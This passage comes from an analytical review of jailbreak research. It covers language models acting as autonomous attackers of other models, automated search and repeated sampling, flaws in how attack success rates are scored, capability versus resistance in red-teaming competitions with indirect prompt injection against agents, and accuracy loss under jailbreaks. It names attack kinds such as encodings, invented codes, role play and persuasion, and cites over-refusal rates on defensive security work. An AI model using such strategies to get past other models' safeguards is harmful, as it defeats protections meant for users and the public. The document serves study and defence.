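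This finding is suggestive at best. Many people who would pass a psychology exam are not persuasive. Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in the others, so 22 attackers give little information about which subject matters most. The social-science questions may also depend more on reading and general knowledge, and less on calculation, than questions in other subjects, in which case the better attackers might just be better writers. A more informative study would measure persuasion directly and check whether it still predicts jailbreaking among models with equal exam scores.

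### Reasoning models that plan their own attacks

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave their attackers more freedom. The attackers were four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they reply. The target never sees this reasoning, so the attacker can plan in private. Each attacker got one set of instructions, which included a list of persuasion techniques, and then held ten-turn conversations with nine targets without further help. The study used 70 forbidden requests. Three models rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker.

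The study is best known for its overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply rated 5. The share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak could be much lower. If each pair had an independent 10% chance on a given request, at least one of the 36 would succeed about 98% of the time.

The rates for individual attackers are more informative, though each combines results from nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-rated reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. The targets varied just as widely. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated reply to at least one attacker for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet for just under 3%.

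Qwen3's result counts against the view that general capability alone determines success at jailbreaking, since it was a large model that competed with DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary benchmarks. Hagendorff and colleagues explain that it often revealed its tactics to the target, despite instructions not to. It also lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Revealing its tactics looks like a failure of ability. Trying to prevent the jailbreak might reflect confusion, or it might reflect safety training, since nobody had removed these attackers' refusals. After succeeding, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Some of the differences between attackers are therefore differences in inclination, which Panfilov and colleagues had tried to remove.

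To test whether reasoning was necessary, Hagendorff and colleagues repeated the experiment on a subset of the requests with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. Only four of 900 replies received the top rating, and they concluded that advanced reasoning is essential. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 supports this conclusion, because the two models share a base model and the average harm rating was 1.85 with R1 but 0.89 with V3. But Qwen3, a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55. The sample was also small, since the 900 replies came from ten requests, each put to nine target models over ten turns. The four top-rated replies could involve anywhere from one to four of those requests, so DeepSeek-V3 would score between 10% and 40% on the measure that gave Qwen3 13%. Reasoning seems to help a great deal in one pair of models, but it was not enough to make Qwen3 an effective attacker.

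Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models gets better at undermining the safeguards of earlier ones. Their four attackers are about the same age, so they can't establish a trend over generations. Panfilov and colleagues' results for attackers are better evidence of one, but they also found that newer targets are harder to break, which suggests a limit to the regression. Old models that remain in use after stronger attackers appear are probably most at risk.

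Scale AI's J2 project (short for "jailbreaking to jailbreak") dealt with refusals differently. A person first jailbroke a model so that it would attack others, and the model then tried various strategies and learned from its failures. On HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a success rate of 93.0% against GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 91.0%. Part of the credit belongs to the person, who had to get past the attacker's own safeguards first.

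Scale AI also found that a jailbroken model could successfully attack an ordinary copy of itself. The attacker can't owe its success to being smarter than the target, because they are the same model. Its job is easier because it can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, while the target has to refuse every time.

Training can also produce good attackers that have little general capability. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes "investigator" models that researchers trained by rewarding them for drawing a chosen behaviour out of a target model. Investigators with only about one billion parameters jailbroke much larger models, which would suggest that jailbreaking can be a separate skill. This is compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that general capability predicts success well, because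 their attackers had no special training in jailbreaking. With such training, a small model can apparently succeed, and an observer who saw only the jailbreak would greatly overestimate the model's general capability.

All of these attackers are well behind the best models of late 2026. If the trend holds, current models should be much better attackers, but they would also face much harder targets.

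### Search, repetition and copying

The strongest objection to treating jailbreaks as a sign of intelligence is that people and programs can find them with hardly any intelligence. The simplest way is to copy a known technique. The attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study mostly used techniques listed in their instructions, "showing little additional creativity". Choosing a suitable technique from a list and fitting it to the conversation takes some intelligence, but much less than inventing the technique.

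Automated search requires no understanding of language. Some search programs make small changes to a string of text, keep the changes that bring the target model closer to complying, and repeat. The resulting text is often gibberish. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often miss these unnatural but effective inputs, and that attackers built on language models are typically less effective than search programs with access to the target's internal workings.

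Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran both kinds of attack on the same 50 requests and three small models. Under one scoring method, a search program succeeded in 27% of cases and a language model that revised its messages succeeded in 21%. Under another, the search program succeeded in 21% and the language model in 46%. At best, the search program did about as well as the language model, and it needed far more attempts. Its settings allowed up to 128,000 candidate strings per search, whereas the language model got at most nine replies from the target per request.

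Repetition needs even less. With a chance p of one in a thousand per try, the earlier formula for blind guessing, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a 63% chance of success after N = 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. The formula can also be turned round to give the number of tries needed for a particular chance of success, S:

N = ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − p)

If each try has a one in a thousand chance of working, an attacker needs about 4,600 tries for a 99% chance of success. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the attacker needs about 46,000. A program might make that many tries, though a person would give up long before that.

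Nguyen and colleagues tested the extreme case of no attack. They sent each of the 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 in its original wording 100 times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the replies varied. On a single try, the model had given no forbidden answers. After 100 tries, their strictest scoring method for this test found at least one forbidden answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. Repeating the requests took no cleverness, and a single refusal was a poor guide to what the model would eventually produce.

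The formula overstates how fast the success rate grows with more tries when some requests are much less likely to succeed than others. Suppose the chance per try is 10% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the rest. After 100 tries, nearly all of the first half would have succeeded but only 1% of the second, so the overall success rate would be about 50%. Applying the formula to the average chance of about 5% would give 99%.

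Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what follows from this unevenness and compared it with experiments. Without an attack, or with a weak one, a few requests are almost perfectly safe, and these dominate once the rest have yielded. After k samples, the share of requests that have produced no unsafe answer is then roughly

C × k^(−ν)

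where C and ν are constants that depend on the model and the requests. If ν is 0.5, for example, an attacker has to take four times as many samples to halve the share that is left. A strong attack changes the shape of the curve, because even the best-protected requests now have some minimum chance of an unsafe answer on every sample:

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The new factor shrinks exponentially. If the minimum chance is 1%, μ is about 0.01, and after 500 samples the factor alone cuts the remaining share to less than a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. In the experiments, attack strings from automated search pushed a small Llama model towards this exponential pattern, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slow pattern even under attack. Repetition can therefore make up for a lack of skill with far fewer attempts against weak targets than against strong ones, which agrees with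 Panfilov and colleagues' results on targets.

Panfilov and colleagues review earlier work that found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker uses more computation to generate them, and less often when the target uses more to reason before it replies. A success rate can therefore reflect how much computation each side used as well as how capable each side is.

### Success per try

One reply is that skill shows in how few tries an attacker needs. By this standard, Panfilov and colleagues' main finding holds up well, because they gave strong and weak attackers the same number of tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 50% within 25 tries would imply a 2.7% chance per try, and a rate of 90% would imply 8.8%. The more capable attackers had more success per message, which repetition alone can't explain.

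They also found that, with many tries, changing which model graded the replies during the attack made no difference to the success rate. The better attackers' advantage therefore probably came from the messages they wrote rather than from better feedback.

Efficiency is not a pure measure of intelligence either. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a program that combines forbidden requests with known tactics. An older version chose the combinations at random. The new version uses a contextual bandit, a simple learning rule that estimates how promising each option is and updates the estimates after every trial. It can learn which tactics work on a particular target and waste fewer tries, but it would be useless at almost any other task, so Legg and Hutter would give it a very low score. Chollet, who cares about how efficiently a system gains skills,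 might give it a little credit, but only within a very narrow field.

The trained investigators pose a similar problem. They may need few tries against a new target because they made a huge number during training. Counting only the later tries makes them look insightful, just as a chess player who has memorised an opening looks insightful for the first dozen moves. A fair measure of their efficiency would include the tries they made in training.

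A large attacker also uses much more computation per message than a small one, so the same number of tries can take very different amounts of work. If a small model is a third as likely to succeed on each try but costs a tenth as much to run, it will jailbreak more targets for the same money. That cost matters to a defender, but the number of tries and how the attacker changed its approach between them matter more for judging its intelligence.

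### What attack success rates measure

The results so far depend on how someone decides which replies count as jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much that decision matters. They ran eight attacks on small versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model checks whether the reply refuses and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. The table shows the results for five of the attacks, averaged over the three target models.

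| Kind of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Language model that revises its messages | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Automated search | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Fictional framing | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| No attack | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranks first under two of the methods and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to the translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't answer the request. The classifier accepts far more of the translations than the Qwen3 judge does but none of the fictional answers, so it is not simply the stricter of the two.

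The Qwen3 judge ranks persuasive rephrasing first, which fits the idea that persuasion is the key skill. But the same model also wrote the persuasive messages, so it might be biased toward approving answers to its own prompts. Nobody has checked its verdicts against independent human labels.

Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Under the original settings, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional framing on Vicuna by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the fictional framing won by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The study is small, with three targets and 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance,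 but chance is still an unlikely explanation for gaps of 50 or 90 percentage points.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, says attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable things and each estimate is accurate. The best-known rates for models as attackers fail the first condition. The 97.14% in Hagendorff and colleagues' study pools 36 pairs of models and counts only top-rated replies as successes. The 93.0% from Scale AI is for one attacker and one target on a different set of requests. These rates therefore don't establish that reasoning models are four points better at jailbreaking than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hagendorff and colleagues declined to compare their rate with other studies for this reason.

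Hagendorff and colleagues also could not check whether all the harmful answers in that study were correct, so some of the top-rated replies may have been detailed nonsense. The three judges agreed well on average harm ratings but only moderately by a stricter measure, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.52. (A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.)

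This criticism weakens Panfilov and colleagues' result less. They used the same requests, number of tries and final judge for every attacker, so an error that affects all attackers equally would move their trend line up or down without changing its direction. Their result would be in doubt only if the judge favoured the more capable attackers. That could happen if those attackers tended to draw out longer and more fluent replies, and the judge overrated the harm in fluent replies. Rescoring the saved replies with several different judges would be an easy way to check.

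## Being jailbroken

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues found that they are, which fits the common description of a jailbroken model as having been fooled, since a more intelligent model would presumably have seen through the trick. However, some attacks work only on models capable enough to follow them, and in the largest public competitions capability was a poor predictor of resistance.

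### Two causes of failure

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. Newer work, such as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), still relies on their explanation.

Wei and colleagues called one fault that allows jailbreaks "competing objectives." Developers train a model to write plausible text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these goals conflict, for instance by pairing a forbidden request with a harmless-looking instruction that a refusal would break. The researchers checked that the instructions mattered by reversing them in one such attack. The original attack got forbidden answers from GPT-4 for 8 of 32 requests, and the reversed one got none. A model that fails in this way may have fully understood the request, but its training gave too much weight to following instructions.

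The other fault is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. The text a model first learns from includes rare languages, file formats and codes. Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested this by putting the 32 requests into a standard text encoding. They read the replies themselves and marked a reply as unclear if the model had not understood the request or the reply went off topic.

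| Target | Forbidden answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three, has by far the lowest success rate, but it mostly couldn't read the requests. Its percentages work out to only three clear replies, one forbidden answer and two refusals, which is about the same share of forbidden answers as GPT-4's 11 out of 32. Three replies are far too few to estimate a rate, but the results don't suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at refusing.

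In tests by Wei and colleagues, the most effective role-play attack worked on 97% of forbidden requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play. The models' abilities and training affected which attacks worked, but when an attacker could pick the best of 28 attacks for each request, all three models gave a forbidden answer every time.

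Wei and colleagues therefore argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers reward, not from the model's size. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse, because a larger model understands more kinds of input and its safety training has to cover them all. Filters must cover these inputs too, since a filter that can't read an encoding can't recognise a dangerous request written in it.

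### Attacks that need a capable target

A standard encoding appears in a model's training data, but *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) studied codes that the attacker invents and the target has to learn during the conversation. As the code gets harder, a small model refuses less often, and the attack's success rate rises at first. Past a certain difficulty, the model can't learn the code at all. It then never refuses, but its replies are incoherent, and the success rate falls to zero. Stronger models can handle harder codes and give more knowledgeable answers in them, so the attack works better on more capable models.

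Yielding to this kind of attack is evidence that a model is capable. Learning an invented code from a few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, although the model is using that ability to do something its developer wanted to prevent.

Developers can break this connection by extending safety training to the code. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried a set of fixed disguises, including standard encodings, about 47,000 times on each of two recent Anthropic models. The disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These models can presumably read such encodings at least as well as GPT-4 could in 2023, so they must have learned to refuse harmful requests written in them. Franco did not test invented codes, which are harder to prepare for.

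### Size and resistance

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes from the same family, which removes many of the differences between developers. Most of the tasks involved sorting texts, for example into spam and ordinary email. A search program added a short string to each text to make the model sort it wrongly.

Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters resisted the attack less well than one about a fiftieth of its size, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

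The pattern was much clearer in the one experiment that used forbidden requests and models with safety training. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the smaller models' weaker refusals can't explain the result. They think larger models learn more from each example of safety training. Their sorting experiments support this, because larger models needed fewer rounds of retraining on attacked texts to become equally resistant. The larger models also coped better when the attacker moved the added string elsewhere near the end of the text, but no model coped reliably when the string came at the start.

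So capability seems to help a model resist if its developer provides the safety training to learn from. It doesn't replace that training.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a more mixed group of 26 chat models. They calculated a general capability score for each model from 12 benchmarks and correlated it with the models' scores on safety tests. Capability correlated at 0.82 with one test of resistance to misleading inputs. In that test, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, on questions that people wrote to catch out earlier models. It measures whether a model can be led into a mistake, and capable models make fewer mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that they are harder to jailbreak.

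The correlation between capability and resistance to actual jailbreaks was negative, at −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people, −0.28 for automated search and −0.43 for jailbreaks written by a language model. The more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, although with only 26 models the first two figures could easily be due to chance. The group included a model with only half a billion parameters, and some of the weakest models may have seemed resistant because they couldn't produce a harmful answer good enough to count.

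### The red-teaming competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held in March and April 2025, that provides the best-known evidence that a model's capability and its resistance to attack are nearly unrelated. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models, in 44 simulated jobs with explicit rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to patient records, and the attacker had to get it to reveal another patient's records. Some attackers wrote to the agent directly. Others used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a log file.

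The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. An attacker could try repeatedly within a session, and the success rate per session was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

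More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed a lot in resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses the competition's data, found that scores on a test of graduate-level science questions explained only 9.7% of the differences in resistance.

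*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 newer models and about 272,000 attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between science score and success rate was −0.31 (r² = 0.096), nearly the same strength as in the earlier competition.

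A correlation of this size is of little use for judging individual models. If both scores follow a bell curve, the model that resists better is also the more capable one in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But the true correlation could be stronger, because with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. Both competitions also concentrated on leading models, many of which have similar science scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Panfilov and colleagues' targets varied much more in capability, which may partly explain why they found a stronger trend.

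Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to jailbreak. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Three models are little evidence on their own, but the result agrees with Howe and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5. Between families, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

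The UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view from its own tests. It timed how long an expert needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One took 10 minutes and the other more than seven hours. The institute attributes most such differences to how much effort a company puts into its defences. It also found that a system with strong defences against biological misuse could be much easier to jailbreak for other purposes. Resistance that came mainly from general intelligence would probably not vary so much by subject.

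### Models stopped at different depths

Comparisons between models always mix up capability with training. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) varied capability within a single model. The versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 they used pass text through 32 layers of computation before producing each word. They attached small modules that let the models answer after 15, 18 or 21 layers, and trained only these modules to imitate the full model. They then ran an automated search attack using 50 forbidden requests from each of two collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The exam in the table is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

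| Version | Exam score | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 15 layers | 31% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 18 layers | 61% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 21 layers | 63% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3, all 32 layers | 62% | 28% | 28% |
| Llama 2, 15 layers | 37% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama 2, all 32 layers | 41% | 44% | 54% |

The least capable version of Llama 3 was the hardest to jailbreak, and the full model was the easiest. Najmuldeen and Mousavi think this shallow version was hard to jailbreak largely because it could barely follow instructions. That is plausible, since its exam score was barely above guessing. But the experiment can't confirm it, because the success rate doesn't distinguish refusals from useless replies.

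The kind of knowledge the exam tests can't be the whole explanation. Between 18 and 32 layers, the exam score hardly changed, but successful attacks rose from 6 out of 100 to 28. Other abilities did improve over those layers. For instance, the score on a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text rose from 58% to 79%.

For Llama 2, the results at 15 and 32 layers differ by four requests out of 50 in each collection, which could be chance. The full Llama 2 was also far easier to jailbreak than Llama 3 was when stopped at 18 layers, even though Llama 2 scored 20 points lower on the exam. The study used only one type of attack, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe their findings as associations.

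### Why the results differ

These results stop looking contradictory once a jailbreak is divided into steps. The target has to understand the request, comply with it, and produce an answer good enough to count:

success rate = P(understands) × P(complies, if it understands) × P(answer is usable, if it complies)

Greater capability raises the first and last of these probabilities, which makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed. The middle one depends mostly on safety training, though a capable model may learn more from that training. The following example uses invented numbers. An attacker makes the same requests in a difficult code and in plain language, which every model understands.

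| Target | Understands the code | Complies | Answer is usable | Success in code | Success in plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, little safety training | 5% | 60% | 30% | 1% | 18% |
| Capable, little safety training | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% | 54% |
| Capable, thorough safety training | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% | 9% |

A tester who wrote requests only in the code would rank the weak model as the safest of the three, although it complies with most of what it understands. With requests in plain language, comparing the weak model with the capable but poorly trained one would suggest that capability makes models more vulnerable. Comparing it with the thoroughly trained one would suggest the opposite.

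Real studies differ in similar ways. Ren and colleagues' group included very weak models, whose answers may often have been unusable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that weaker models also lose more of their accuracy when jailbroken, which would make their forbidden answers even worse. In the competitions, nearly every model was capable enough to understand the attacks and carry out the requests in them, so most of the variation came from how readily each one complied. Howe and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models all came from one developer, which made the effect of size easier to see.

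### What yielding indicates

Some of the most recent evidence comes from Franco's tests of three Anthropic models from 2026. A language model without safeguards attacked each one with 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods. One was a search, in which the attacker revised its messages after seeing the target's replies. In the other, it rewrote the request once in a persuasive form. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

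| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success when the model replied, search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success when the model replied, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and was the easiest to jailbreak. Under the search attack, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 mainly because it often returned nothing. When it did reply, it was about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the differences between the models remained large even among requests that got a reply.

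Part of Fable 5.1's result may be due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against it but not against the other two models. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size. A stronger attacker should have done better on every subject, but the search attack's success rate on requests that endanger children fell by almost half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The models also had different weak points. Attacks about cybersecurity succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, whereas attacks about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. It is hard to see how a single quantity called intelligence could produce that pattern.

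How much a successful jailbreak reveals about a model's capability depends on the attack. In Wei and colleagues' data, GPT-4 was 11 times as likely as GPT-3.5 Turbo to give a forbidden answer to an encoded request, so such an answer from an unknown model would multiply the odds that it was GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11. This figure is rough because it depends on a single answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the role-play attack the factor is 0.77, so a forbidden answer would make the weaker model slightly more likely. Any modern chatbot can understand a persuasive request in plain language, so a forbidden answer to one mostly indicates a gap in the safety training for that subject and style of request.

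Some attacks are also harder to resist. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and reran them on the other models, where their success rates ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A model's failure therefore tells us much less about it when the attack also defeats the most resistant model than when the attack works only on poorly defended ones.

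Resistance is just as ambiguous, but a tester can often find the reason for it by sending a harmless request in the same disguise. When Wei and colleagues did this, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not answer even a harmless request that was encoded. Encoded attacks therefore rarely succeeded against it because it lacked the ability to respond to them. Claude v1.3 refused the harmless request when it was framed as role play, so its perfect record against role-play attacks came partly from refusing the format itself, which does not require telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

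## How well a model performs once jailbroken

Some people believe that a jailbreak reveals a smarter model hidden by guardrails. This belief mixes the claim that a jailbroken model answers questions it would otherwise refuse with the claim that it reasons better, even on questions it would have answered anyway.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. According to *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making computers harder to attack) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, although both are ordinary work for defenders. Suppose a model refuses 44% of the questions on a test and gets 80% of the rest right, for a score of about 45%. If a jailbreak stops the refusals but lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, its score rises to 60%. The model would look much better while reasoning worse, so a fair test of reasoning has to leave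 refusals out.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, noticed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates produced vague or incoherent answers. They suspected that jailbreaks make models more likely to comply but less capable, and ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks to separate these effects. In one, they put forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that a jailbreak could change only the quality of its answers. In the other, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with each jailbreak applied. With so few questions, the score for any single jailbreak could easily be off by six points, but in both experiments the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

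Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answers. A jailbreak tax of zero means that the jailbreak didn't reduce accuracy, and a negative tax would mean that it increased accuracy.

Real forbidden requests rarely have known correct answers, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions that do, such as school mathematics problems, either by instructing them to refuse or by training them further. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention things like unicorns.

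Without a jailbreak, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 93.9% of the school problems. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks reduced accuracy very little, and an attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much accuracy the model lost. The largest loss for Claude was 26%. The rewriting model was instructed not to change the question itself, but if it sometimes did, part of the loss under that attack came from garbled questions rather than worse reasoning.

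The best attacks only brought the models back to about their normal accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues infer that teaching the models to refuse had reduced their ability only slightly. This inference applies only to the refusals added for the experiment, because the comparison models still had whatever safety training their developers had given them.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the performance a model loses when jailbroken depends on how capable the model is. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the request, and most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. The questions were harmless, multiple-choice and mainly about biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking, such as requesting an immediate answer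 or asking the model to reason first, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak.

The table shows the weakest model and the strongest, which was Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
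| Biology knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Average | 61.2% | 40.8% | 83.6% | 76.5% |

On the science questions, Haiku lost 25.5 percentage points, or 39% of its starting accuracy. Averaged over the five tests, Haiku lost 20.4 points (33.1% in relative terms) and Opus lost 7.1 points (7.7%). Haiku's average loss was 2.9 times as large as Opus's in points but 4.3 times as large in relative terms, because Opus started from higher scores, so each point was a smaller share of them.

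On the cloning test, which model lost more depends on the measure. Opus lost more points (23.8 against 17.9) but a smaller share of its original accuracy (25% against 31%). The relative loss better shows how much of a model's ability survives, and the loss in points better shows how many more answers will be wrong.

The cloning test also accounts for two thirds of Opus's total loss. Opus lost an average of 2.9 points on the other four tests. The cloning scores are consistent with a test of 33 questions. If so, each question is worth about three points, and the normal score of 97.0% means one mistake.

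Raw scores understate the damage to the weaker model, Haiku, because the science test has four options per question and a model that guessed every answer would still get about 25%. Haiku lost 64% of its advantage over guessing, while Opus lost 8%.

Much of the difference between models comes from how well they decode the requests. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated with accuracy at 0.79. A model that can't decode a question has to guess at the answer, so much of Haiku's loss of accuracy probably comes from failing to understand the questions rather than reasoning poorly about them. But jailbreaks that didn't encode the request also reduced Haiku's accuracy much more than that of the other models, whose losses from typical jailbreaks of this kind were in single digits.

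Time to think matters too. Without the maximum thinking setting, Opus 4.6 had an average relative loss of 11.4%, compared with 7.7% with it.

### Tasks that need more reasoning

Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tests that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test required by comparing a model's best normal score with its score when it had to answer immediately. The difference was about 1 point for biology knowledge and 25 points for graduate-level science. Averaged over all the models, the jailbreak tax was 12.0% on biology knowledge and 21.8% on science. They call this pattern suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differed in subject and length.

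A preliminary experiment found larger losses when the model worked as an agent. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It normally scored 58.6%, but under nine jailbreaks its score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The agent was supposed to stay in code throughout the coded jailbreaks, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the code. A skilled attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability, so the 40% loss reflects these particular adaptations more than agents in general.

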